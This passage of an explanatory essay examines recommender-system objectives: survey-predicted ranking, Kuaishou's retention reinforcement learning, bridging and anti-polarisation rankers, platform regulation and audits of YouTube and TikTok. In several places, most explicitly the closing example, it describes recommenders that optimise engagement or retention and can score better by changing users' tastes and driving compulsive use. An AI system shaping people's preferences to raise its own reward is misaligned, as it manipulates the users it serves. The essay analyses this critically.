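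Opening the app may itself be a compulsion, though the model treats it as a decision made by the reflective self. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and classified 27% as highly likely to be addicted. A questionnaire isn't a diagnosis, but daily visits by people like these are poor evidence of what they would choose on reflection.

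### Functional misalignment

Lerman's 2026 paper combines these problems into one theory. She defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what an algorithm optimises, which is predictable behaviour, and the human goals that the predictions should serve. Nobody has to intend it, and the system can work exactly as designed. She proposes three causes:

- Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so models learn mostly from them.
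- Recommendations change behaviour, which then becomes training data.
- Across millions of people, these loops produce effects that no single recommendation would, such as hostility between political groups.

Lerman concludes from this that neither longer histories nor more accurate models will solve the problem, because even a model that perfectly predicts what holds someone's attention is predicting the wrong thing. This follows if the extra data only records more of the same behaviour. But other kinds of data can help, and she calls for surveys and studies that follow people over time.

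The paper presents no new data, and its argument depends heavily on the claim that quick reactions are easier to predict. Lerman supports this claim with research showing that overloaded people rely more on mental shortcuts, but that research did not test a working recommender. She also attributes polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers to the same mismatch, though she acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems.

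In her theory the mismatch is structural, whereas in Kleinberg and colleagues' model it depends on what is in the catalogue. A service that offered only lectures of similar quality, none of which left viewers craving more, could maximise viewing time and still serve its users well. Maximising viewing time may serve users badly on a short-video app that lets anyone upload, because its catalogue isn't limited in this way.

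## Ranking by surveys, retention and social effects

The people in the Twitter audit rated every tweet before the researchers reordered them, but a platform can ask users about only a tiny fraction of what it shows. If an app plays five billion videos in a day and collects 5,000 survey answers, it gets one answer for every million plays. Almost every ranking decision therefore has to rely on a model's estimate of what the user would have said.

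### Predicting survey answers

A platform can survey a random sample of users, train a model to predict survey answers, and add the predictions to its scoring formula. YouTube's model of viewers' star ratings is one example. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarised were already using such surveys.

Suppose a formula based on predicted engagement scores the brothers' kitchen video 0.50 for Dev and the chemist's sourdough video 0.40. A survey model estimates a 0.3 chance that he would call the brothers' video worth his time, and a 0.7 chance for the chemist's. If the designers add this prediction to the score with a weight of 0.2, the brothers' video still ranks higher, by 0.56 to 0.54. With a weight of 0.5, the chemist's video ranks higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The order changes at a weight of 0.25, so the designers have to choose a weight here too.

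The predictions are rough, and one platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If users would call half of all videos worth their time, and the model picks the half it expects them to approve of, a correlation of 0.2 means that they would call about 60% of its picks worth their time, compared with 40% of the rest. Such a model is often wrong about a single video but can still improve the average over billions. Several platforms also found that a single model did better on some subjects than others, for example on cats than on politics or the reverse, so they might have to collect extra answers on the subjects where it did badly.

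The wording of the question also matters. Several workshop participants said that people almost always choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is too low a standard to separate decent videos from excellent ones. YouTube once addressed this by offering five options, four of them favourable, ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Even a survey question that sets a low bar can be useful for ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, although the question isn't about accuracy. Facebook supplemented its surveys with a model that predicted taps on the small X in the corner of a post. Using this model in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

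### Facebook's "bad for the world" classifier

In 2020, Facebook also asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. This question is about a post's effect on everybody, so someone can enjoy a post and still call it bad for the world. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that a team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and then demoted those posts.

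In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to an internal summary. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. A larger number of objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version. A spokesman said no change to the feed was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent".

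Roose and colleagues don't report how far sessions fell or how long the tests ran. The length matters because early losses can reverse, as they did with Facebook's quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues note that YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it. Nobody outside Facebook can tell whether the losses from its stronger demotion would also have reversed.

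### Interest surveys on Facebook Reels

Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps to keep users, though several platforms had told them privately that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) now provides some public evidence.

In a random share of viewing sessions, Meta asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just watched matches their interests. It weights the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't, and converts them to yes or no. A small model then learns to predict the answer from inputs that include the main ranking model's predictions, such as the chance of a like. Because the main model has already learned from an enormous record of behaviour, the small one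 has much less to learn from the scarce survey answers.

Meta previously used a hand-written rule to guess which videos matched people's interests. The survey model improved on it:

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos judged a match that were one | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches identified | 45.4% | 66.1% |

More than a third of the videos the new model classifies as matches are still mistakes. Meta therefore uses the prediction as one input to the final formula, which modestly boosts likely matches and demotes unlikely ones. Meta also uses the model during candidate generation to find more videos that suit a user's interests.

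In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The changes in engagement and violations are more informative than the better ratings, which would be expected from a system trained to predict ratings. Meta also reports higher retention but gives no figure, and it doesn't say how long the tests ran or what counts as total engagement.

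This survey corrects for misleading clicks better than for compulsive viewing, because a video can match someone's interests even if she wishes she hadn't started it. In the party host example, a guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips would truthfully agree that chips match her interests.

### Ranking for return visits

Instead of asking people, a platform can watch whether they come back. To do this, engineers have to give a recommendation credit for things that happen hours or days later. The usual method is a discounted sum of rewards:

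R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the first session, r₂ the reward from the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later sessions count.

Kuaishou uses a version in which smaller is better. As Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, explain, the system adds up the gaps between a user's sessions and tries to make the discounted total as small as possible. Suppose it could show someone either of two feeds, with these results over two sessions:

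| Feed | Gap after session 1 | Gap after session 2 | Total if γ = 0 | Total if γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly pranks | 10 hours | 30 hours | 10 | 10 + 0.95 × 30 = 38.5 |
| Mixed | 14 hours | 16 hours | 14 | 14 + 0.95 × 16 = 29.2 |

With γ at 0, the system counts only the first gap and chooses the pranks. At 0.95, Kuaishou's setting, it chooses the mixed feed. In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, a basic version of the method also brought users back sooner with γ at 0.9 than at 0, after an average of 1.96 days rather than 2.00.

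The system doesn't choose videos directly. It sets the weights that Facebook's and X's employees set by hand, and sets them afresh each time a user needs more videos:

1. Existing models predict eight reactions to each candidate video, including watch time, a like, a follow and a comment.
2. A network called the actor reads the user's profile and recent history and produces eight weights, each between 0 and 4.
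3. The system computes the weighted sum for each video and shows the six with the highest scores.
4. When the user next opens the app, the time she was away becomes the penalty for the previous session.
5. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the discounted sum of future gaps. Training adjusts the actor to produce weights that make this estimate smaller.

Workshop participants described the problem this is meant to solve. Finding by experiment which weights maximise retention would take many large, long tests, so engineers can try only a few combinations. Old logs contain far more data, but people whose items were ranked with different weights also differed in other ways, which makes the effect of the weights hard to isolate.

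Return times are hard to learn from. People stay away because of holidays or news as well as bad recommendations, so Cai and colleagues divide the actual time between visits by a predicted time. Very active users return quickly whatever they see, so the researchers train separate actors for more and less active users. Because users return hours or days after seeing the videos, they also reward the actor for seconds watched, likes, follows, comments and shares, which it can learn from sooner. Kuaishou's retention system therefore still optimizes partly for immediate engagement.

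In a live test against a standard automatic search for good weights, the new system eventually raised the number of times people opened the app by 0.45% and daily users by 0.2%. The share of people returning the next day rose by 0.053%, and the share returning a week later by 0.063%. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply over the next 20, which the engineers don't explain. A typical launch test would have missed much of this improvement.

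These effects are small in percentage terms, but 0.2% of 100 million daily users is 200,000 people, and retention is very hard to change on established platforms. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a later Kuaishou system that raised weekly retention by 0.021% in a test on a fifth of users, and calls even 0.02% highly significant at that scale. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that another change at Kuaishou increased daily users by 0.069%, with an uncertainty range of 0.01% to 0.13%.

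Kuaishou's objective also has a shorter horizon than the word "retention" suggests. With a discount factor of 0.95 per session, the weight on a gap between visits halves after about 14 sessions, or two days for somebody who opens the app seven times a day. Regret that builds up over months would hardly affect the sum. Like any measure of return visits, the sum also counts compulsive ones. A system that optimizes over several sessions may also score better by changing what people like.

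It is also hard to tell which recommendation brought someone back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a narrower target at Pinterest, where people save images called Pins. The model learns to predict whether a user who saves a Pin will come back to it within a day or a week, which links the return to a particular recommendation. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. This result does not show that people used Pinterest more overall.

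Engineers can also search for early signs of a lasting change in habits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) identifies people who were active on at most one day a week in the two weeks before a given day and on at least three days a week in the two weeks after it. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples ranks the kinds of activity on that day by how well they predict the change. The results are only candidates for live tests, since the activity may not cause the change. People who are about to use an app more may explore it more for other reasons.

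### Asking people whether they will return

Meta has combined surveys with retention. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and similar numbers about whether a video matched people's interests and whether it was worth their time.

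A model that used only behaviour and background information correctly predicted whether someone would return the next day 78% of the time. Adding people's answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%. The other two questions made no significant difference, although one of them is nearly the same as the question Meta uses for Reels. This is consistent with Meta's reported gains. A person's opinion of one video can be a poor predictor of whether she will return the next day, even if a feed full of better matches would make her more likely to return.

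The engineers then trained a model to predict the answers and used it to adjust each post's score:

- If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, add a fixed boost, α.
- If it is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − the predicted chance).
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.5. A post with a prediction of 0.8 gains 0.05, a post with 0.5 is unaffected, and a post with 0.2 loses 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. The engineers chose the thresholds so that about 80% of boosts would be correct, but only about 60% of demotions. About two in five demotions would therefore be mistakes, which is a good reason to make the penalty small near the threshold.

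In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026, and "not interested" taps fell by 2.6%. People also skipped less and reported fewer posts. Bakhshi and colleagues say the study supports only short-term claims. The survey question also asks for a forecast, so a user who wishes she could stop scrolling might honestly answer "very likely".

### Bridging-based ranking

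Return visits don't measure how a feed affects the way people treat each other. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya, 2023) proposes designing systems to increase understanding and trust between opposing groups while leaving room for disagreement. The most common method ranks items by "diverse approval", meaning approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simple version called max-min agreement, which ranks each item by its approval in the group that likes it least. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of Reds and Blues:

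| Post | Reds who approve | Blues who approve | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the Blues | 90% | 4% | 47% | 4% |
| Careful argument for the Red view of abortion | 75% | 15% | 45% | 15% |
| Explanation of a tax bill | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 40% |
| Photo of a puppy | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

Ranking by average approval puts the insult first and the puppy last. Ranking by max-min agreement reverses the order. Designers can define the groups in advance, as here, or use an algorithm to infer them from people's past ratings.

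The best-known use of bridging is X's Community Notes, in which users write notes adding context to posts. X shows a note publicly only if, roughly speaking, people on both sides of politics rate it helpful. ICIP's *Peace in the digital age* reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have been testing similar systems. But these systems choose notes, and platforms have rarely applied bridging to the feed itself. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that X began to explore this in June 2025 with a pilot in which selected contributors rated posts that had drawn early likes from people with different views. X planned to use the ratings to develop an open-source algorithm for finding such posts. The weights X published in August 2026 include none for approval from both sides.

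Facebook had some early evidence for the idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal study in which comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments that engaged only one side.

### Demoting partisan animosity on X

Designers can also try to reduce hostility by targeting the posts thought to cause it. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a ranking objective. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested the approach on X.

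The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that reordered the "For you" feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post with at least four. Before any reordering, flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

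Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 took part in an experiment that pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and 529 in one that added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order. The researchers observed everyone for three days and then changed the treated groups' feeds for seven. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees before and after the experiment, and also answered short surveys inside the feed.

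| Difference from the control group | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, degrees | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed, points out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed, points out of 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All of these are statistically significant, but the range for the rise in warmth is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. Almost three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The opposite results in the two experiments are also reassuring, since chance is unlikely to produce such a close match.

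Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and conclude that a platform could probably make the change with little loss of engagement. Their data are too limited to establish this. People who saw fewer flagged posts had a repost rate of 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and a like rate of 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Those gaps may be due to chance, but they would be alarming at a company like Kuaishou, where engineers treat a 0.1% change in daily users as meaningful.

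### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In a much larger and longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers at once on Facebook, Reddit and X, using a browser extension that reordered, added or removed posts. Three of the rankers came from a competition in which a panel of experts judged ideas from outside researchers. The test ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings.

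The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation, which measures how people feel about supporters of each party and whether they would be comfortable having friends who support the other party. The table shows changes measured in standard deviations.

| Ranker | What it changes | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
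| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and moves down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy expectations, such as a liberal taking a conservative position | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on civic matters with ones that a language model predicts both parties would value | Not significant |
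| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. American polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year on this measure, so the effect equals roughly two and a half years of that increase. The gap shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own party.

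The estimates for all five rankers pointed towards less polarisation, and the differences between them could be due to chance. But the results support bridging less strongly than the combined figure suggests. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to Ovadya's idea, didn't have a significant effect. It also used a language model to predict what Republicans and Democrats would value, so the experiment didn't test ranking by real approval from both sides.

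Treated users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume its current ranking already gets as much use as possible, and that a feed that is better for society may not always hurt its business. But the extension worked only on computers, so users who found the altered feed dull could have switched to their phones, where the researchers couldn't measure their time or change what they saw.

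People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes" rankers caused most of this effect. Both showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, and news can be depressing. Of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" looks like the better choice because it had no significant effect on reported experience.

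The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. They found significant effects on three of the ten main outcomes they had chosen in advance. The polarisation result needs replicating, because it was one of ten tested and only just passed the usual significance threshold. A similar result from X makes it more credible. The effect might be larger if a platform applied such a ranking to everyone, because creators might also become less hostile to keep their reach.

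Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. After Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" ranking, it surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had it and those who had gone six months without it. Narrow goals are easier to reach. For example, one platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but would find it hard to raise anybody's general well-being. An average can also hide a concentrated effect, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

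### Who chooses the social goal

In the Reds and Blues example, max-min agreement demoted the insult, but it also put the careful argument about abortion far below the puppy. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they applied bridging to 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version raised the quality of the sources at the top of the ranking, but could also push down links about controversial subjects. They suggest adapting the method to the topic. For instance, a platform could compare posts about abortion only with each other, and decide separately how much of the feed to give them.

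Approval from both sides may not be the right standard. In Alabama in 1963, a post calling for an end to segregation would have had very little approval from most white residents, so max-min agreement would have ranked it low. Tech Policy Press' *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* questions the ideal behind bridging, that opposing sides should understand each other. Supporters of bridging acknowledge part of the problem, asking in Nieman Lab which divides a platform should bridge and whether the method might favour mainstream opinions over those of minorities. Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict more constructive, without removing it or enforcing agreement, but somebody still has to define "constructive" for the classifier.

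Companies that use surveys still influence this choice because they choose the questions. Workshop participants pointed out that a platform can try different wordings until an innocuous one produces answers that justify a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

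Companies can also choose their goals for political reasons. Facebook built a classifier for "hate bait", posts that break no rules but provoke many hateful comments. Two people told Roose and colleagues that the policy team restricted it to groups after finding that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, disputed this. He said that using it on pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that an opponent could reduce a page's reach by flooding it with abuse.

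### Long-term value as a rule for platforms

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes that platforms leave more of the choice to users by optimising for long-term user value. This means what people want for themselves when they think about it and look ahead. Platforms could learn this from settings, surveys, deliberate actions or predictions of any of these. The report favours this approach over laws against personalisation, such as New York's, which restrict a feed's inputs but not its objective.

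For the United States, the group recommends that:

- Platforms offer a choice of recommenders, at least one of which optimises for long-term value.
- Minors get such a recommender by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform doesn't know enough about what has long-term value for them.
- Platforms disclose their input data, the weights in their formulas, how they measure long-term value and how they judge the teams that design recommenders.
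- Platforms keep some users out of design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them.

Outside the United States, where free-speech law is less of an obstacle, the group would make long-term value the default for adults too. Defaults matter because few people change settings. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about hiding the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn this setting on themselves, 0.72% did, but 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them.

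Platforms could easily exploit the definition of long-term value. The group says a platform can't prove long-term value with engagement alone and needs evidence of what people have explicitly said they want. But the disclosure rule lets each company choose its own measure, and the group's examples include daily use over time. A company with Kuaishou's objective could publish it and claim to comply. Moehring and colleagues suggest checking such claims with independent surveys of regret. They cite a 2024 poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. But wishing an app had never been invented is different from regretting what it showed last night, so regulators would need to ask more specific questions.

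Under the proposed disclosure of weights, companies would report only which quartile each weight falls into, because raw numbers are hard to interpret and companies may call them trade secrets. If Facebook had cut the value of a reshare from 30 likes to 15, the reshare would probably have stayed in the top quartile, so the disclosure would not have changed. X's August 2026 release already gives exact weights. Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that requires platforms to disclose how they weight quality and users' explicit preferences relative to engagement.

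Disclosing the metrics companies use to judge their teams could reveal more than disclosing their ranking formulas. Facebook's formula alone would not have shown that a drop in sessions had led the company to weaken its demotion of posts that users considered bad for the world. The group also recommends auditing these metrics, since a company could otherwise publish one set and reward its engineers for another.

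## How far designers control the result

Disclosure rules and better objectives help only if a company that changes its recommender gets roughly the result it wanted. One could argue that it will, because designers choose the data and the objective, the trained model's rankings follow from those choices, and designers therefore control what people see.

How far designers control the result depends on whether "control" means setting a goal, predicting its effects or correcting them, and a company can be good at one of these and very bad at another. Designers do set the goal, as YouTube's managers did when they replaced clicks with watch time. Predicting the effects is harder, as Facebook found after it counted a reshare as much as 30 likes. Designers may also be able to correct an effect they didn't predict if they can measure it.

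### Data that other people supply

Designers choose which records to train a recommender on, but users and creators decide what those records contain, and some of them take the recommender into account when they do.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports an online survey in which 32 of 100 people said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what other people would see. Some people do this in groups, such as readers on TikTok who have organised to boost books by authors they think the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and her co-authors use game theory to work out when such a campaign succeeds.

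Suppose 100 mainstream readers all rate a bestseller 1, and nine others rate only an obscure novel, also at 1. A recommender based on matrix factorisation keeps the strongest patterns in the table of ratings and drops the rest. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which in a table this simple is the rating times the square root of the number of people who gave it, so the bestseller scores 10 and the novel 3. If the system has too little data to detect patterns weaker than 4, it learns nothing about the nine readers and shows them the bestseller.

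Now 20 of the mainstream readers start rating the novel 0.9, although they don't much care for it. The weaker pattern rises to about 4.6, so the system detects it and recommends the novel to the nine readers. The 20 still get the bestseller, which they rate higher. But if all 100 did the same, the weaker pattern would fall to 2.2, because the novel would look like something everybody reads along with the bestseller.

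The campaigns in Fedorova and colleagues' model must also be strong enough for the system to detect the minority's taste, but not so strong that it misclassifies the participants as members of the minority. Within those limits, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform also gains if it wants engagement, because participants click on more things.

The researchers tested the idea on records from the book site Goodreads, using a small language model as the recommender. They altered the histories of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, adding interactions with ten niche authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. A real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers, so the experiment is stronger evidence that altered histories can change recommendations than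 that a real campaign would succeed.

Creators have stronger reasons to adapt, because their income can depend on a few hits. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan cites data showing that, on average, an account's most popular video gets 64 times as many views as its median video on TikTok and 40 times as many on YouTube. Many creators respond by posting a lot and hoping something goes viral. He also cites research finding that American politicians became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts got more attention.

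*Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Sabet and Lin, 2025) found the same incentive in 51,680 political TikTok videos, among which toxic and partisan ones drew more engagement despite moderation. That doesn't show that anyone became more toxic to gain engagement. The Polish party that told Facebook it had turned more negative is more direct evidence, though blaming Facebook also gave the party an excuse.

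### Choices outside the model

The argument also leaves out decisions made outside training. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over a year. TikTok's feed starts the next video after a swipe, which affects what people watch and what the model can learn from them.

Demoting a post can have an effect out of proportion to the size of the demotion. Narayanan simulated a post that spreads from person to person, then demoted it by making people less likely to see it. A 10% reduction hardly affected the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold. This is probably because a post keeps spreading only if each viewer brings in more than one new viewer on average. If that average starts at 1.2, a 10% cut leaves 1.08 and the post keeps growing, while a 20% cut leaves 0.96 and it dies out. A moderator who had tried only the 10% reduction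 would have concluded that demotion doesn't work.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a temporary campaign that was part of a content moderation effort for social good. The designers had thought of the campaign as a message to users, but it also changed the recommender's training data by changing what users did. After the recommender trained on the new behaviour, the platform became more engaging, and this effect outlasted the campaign. The paper recommends judging such campaigns by their long-term effects on the whole system, because the immediate results would not have shown this effect.

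### Narayanan's case against control

Narayanan thinks engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their recommenders. His main example is Facebook's attempts to repair its 2018 weights, and he gives several reasons why such attempts go wrong.

Companies want to be neutral between kinds of content, except for posts that break their rules or come close. They demote a growing list of things but have no view of what should do well. In practice, neutrality favors the people who are best at getting engagement and those who already have an audience. The top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of tweet views.

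Another limit on designers' control is the belief that the algorithm makes better choices than they do. Narayanan imagines an engineer responding to a proposal to show more posts from colleagues during working hours and more about parties in the evening. The engineer replies that the model will learn this pattern if people want it, and that engineers shouldn't interfere if people secretly want to goof off at work. Rejecting enough proposals this way leaves engineers with only a few weights to adjust.

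The last reason is that designers can't measure all of a feed's effects. An A/B test can show that a feed bores people or leaves them feeling bad the next day. It will probably miss someone who decides after six months that the app has done her no good, because the company will have made many other changes by then and can rarely keep a test running that long. It also can't measure harm to society, because if a feed damages an election, the control group is affected too.

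Deliberate changes to ranking have measurable effects. Increasing or reducing the number of hostile political posts people saw on X changed how warmly they felt towards the other party. YouTube says its 2019 changes cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. This is the company's own figure, but even a reduction half as large would mean that designers have a lot of control.

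Both sides can be right, because they are mostly discussing different things. YouTube reduced people's exposure to a category it had defined, whereas Narayanan's claim is about the later effects on users, creators and politics. The effects on X were real but small. Neutrality and deference to the model are also policies, which a company could drop immediately. A change of policy wouldn't solve the harder problem of measuring harm that reaches everybody at once.

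### How much is user demand?

Another objection is that people would see much the same things whatever designers did, because they go looking for them. In an example from *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. A simple count would include this visit in the recommender's effect, but she might have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts had put recommenders' share of a site's activity and revenue at 10% to 30%, which is too high according to the paper.

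A company can measure its recommender's effect by withholding it from some customers. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a test at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where 95% of customers got personalised recommendations and 5% got popular items. The personalised group searched and clicked more and was more likely to buy. Outsiders can't run such a test, so they need another way to make the comparison.

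Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, started with the viewing histories of real people, from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen had recorded. They picked 125 histories, including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are too rare to turn up in an ordinary sample. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed fixed rules:

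- Play the top recommendation beside the current video.
- Play a random one of the top 30 beside it.
- Play a random one of the top 15 on the homepage.

On average, all three rules led to videos that were less partisan than those the person had actually watched. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's viewing history. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to videos a centrist had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar recommendations after 30 to 40 videos, though a few stayed on the homepage until the end of the 90-video test.

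Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly explain what they watch, and that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, make it more moderate. They point out that when the right-wing site Parler shut down, its users found similar material elsewhere.

The design works well for testing whether passively following YouTube's recommendations leads to more partisan videos than a person actually watched. It doesn't show what she would have watched without a recommender. She made her recorded choices on a site full of recommendations, and if she picked the angriest of 30 suggestions, that counts as her preference in the study, although YouTube had put it on the list. Earlier recommendations may also have helped to form the taste seen in her first 60 videos. The results cover desktop viewing after the 2019 changes, so they can't show whether YouTube's older recommender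 radicalised people. They may even show that designers had fixed it, which would be evidence that designers can control the result.

### A partisan skew on TikTok

The TikTok audit by Ibrahim and colleagues removed users' choices instead of measuring them. Every week from late April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. According to PsyPost, each account had a stated age between 22 and 24. An account played up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, matched for followers and likes, and then, for six days, played whatever the feed recommended.

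Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the other side than Republican accounts did. Most of the opposing content in Democratic feeds attacked Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts were shown, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts were shown. Much of the opposing content in Democratic feeds was about immigration, crime and foreign policy, while much of it in Republican feeds was about abortion.

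*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* tests whether popularity explains the skew toward Republican videos in TikTok's feeds. It describes 48 models of what the feeds would have looked like if likes, comments, shares and follower counts had explained the skew. The real skew was substantially larger in every case. But those are public counts, and TikTok also uses private ones, such as whether people watch to the end. A video that people finish without liking would look unpopular in all 48 models, so engagement may explain more of the skew than the models show.

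The Republican training videos also came more often from independent creators and the Democratic ones from officeholders, so TikTok may have inferred that the Democratic accounts liked official speeches. The team acknowledges this imbalance. It also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content favourable to their side. This fits the audit, though the survey measured people's impressions of their feeds rather than what the feeds actually showed.

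The YouTube study and the TikTok audit are compatible, because a feed could be milder than its heaviest partisans would choose and still treat the two parties unequally. After training, the TikTok accounts watched every video they were shown, so their own choices can't have caused the inequality in that period, but other users' behaviour and the supply of videos could have. The audit's researchers say they can't tell whether TikTok designed the skew or it emerged from the system. If TikTok's engineers never intended it, they controlled the objective without foreseeing its effect on political news.

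### How a recommender can gain by changing tastes

A recommender system that is rewarded for users' later behaviour can learn to change their tastes as well as discover them, if doing so increases its reward.

Suppose a woman clicks on 50% of the cooking videos and 40% of the true-crime videos she sees, but seeing one true-crime video raises her chance of clicking on the next one to 70%. The system makes two recommendations and multiplies the value of the second click by γ, a discount factor like the one in Kuaishou's retention system.

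1. With γ at 0, only the first click counts. Cooking scores 0.5 and true crime 0.4, so she gets cooking.
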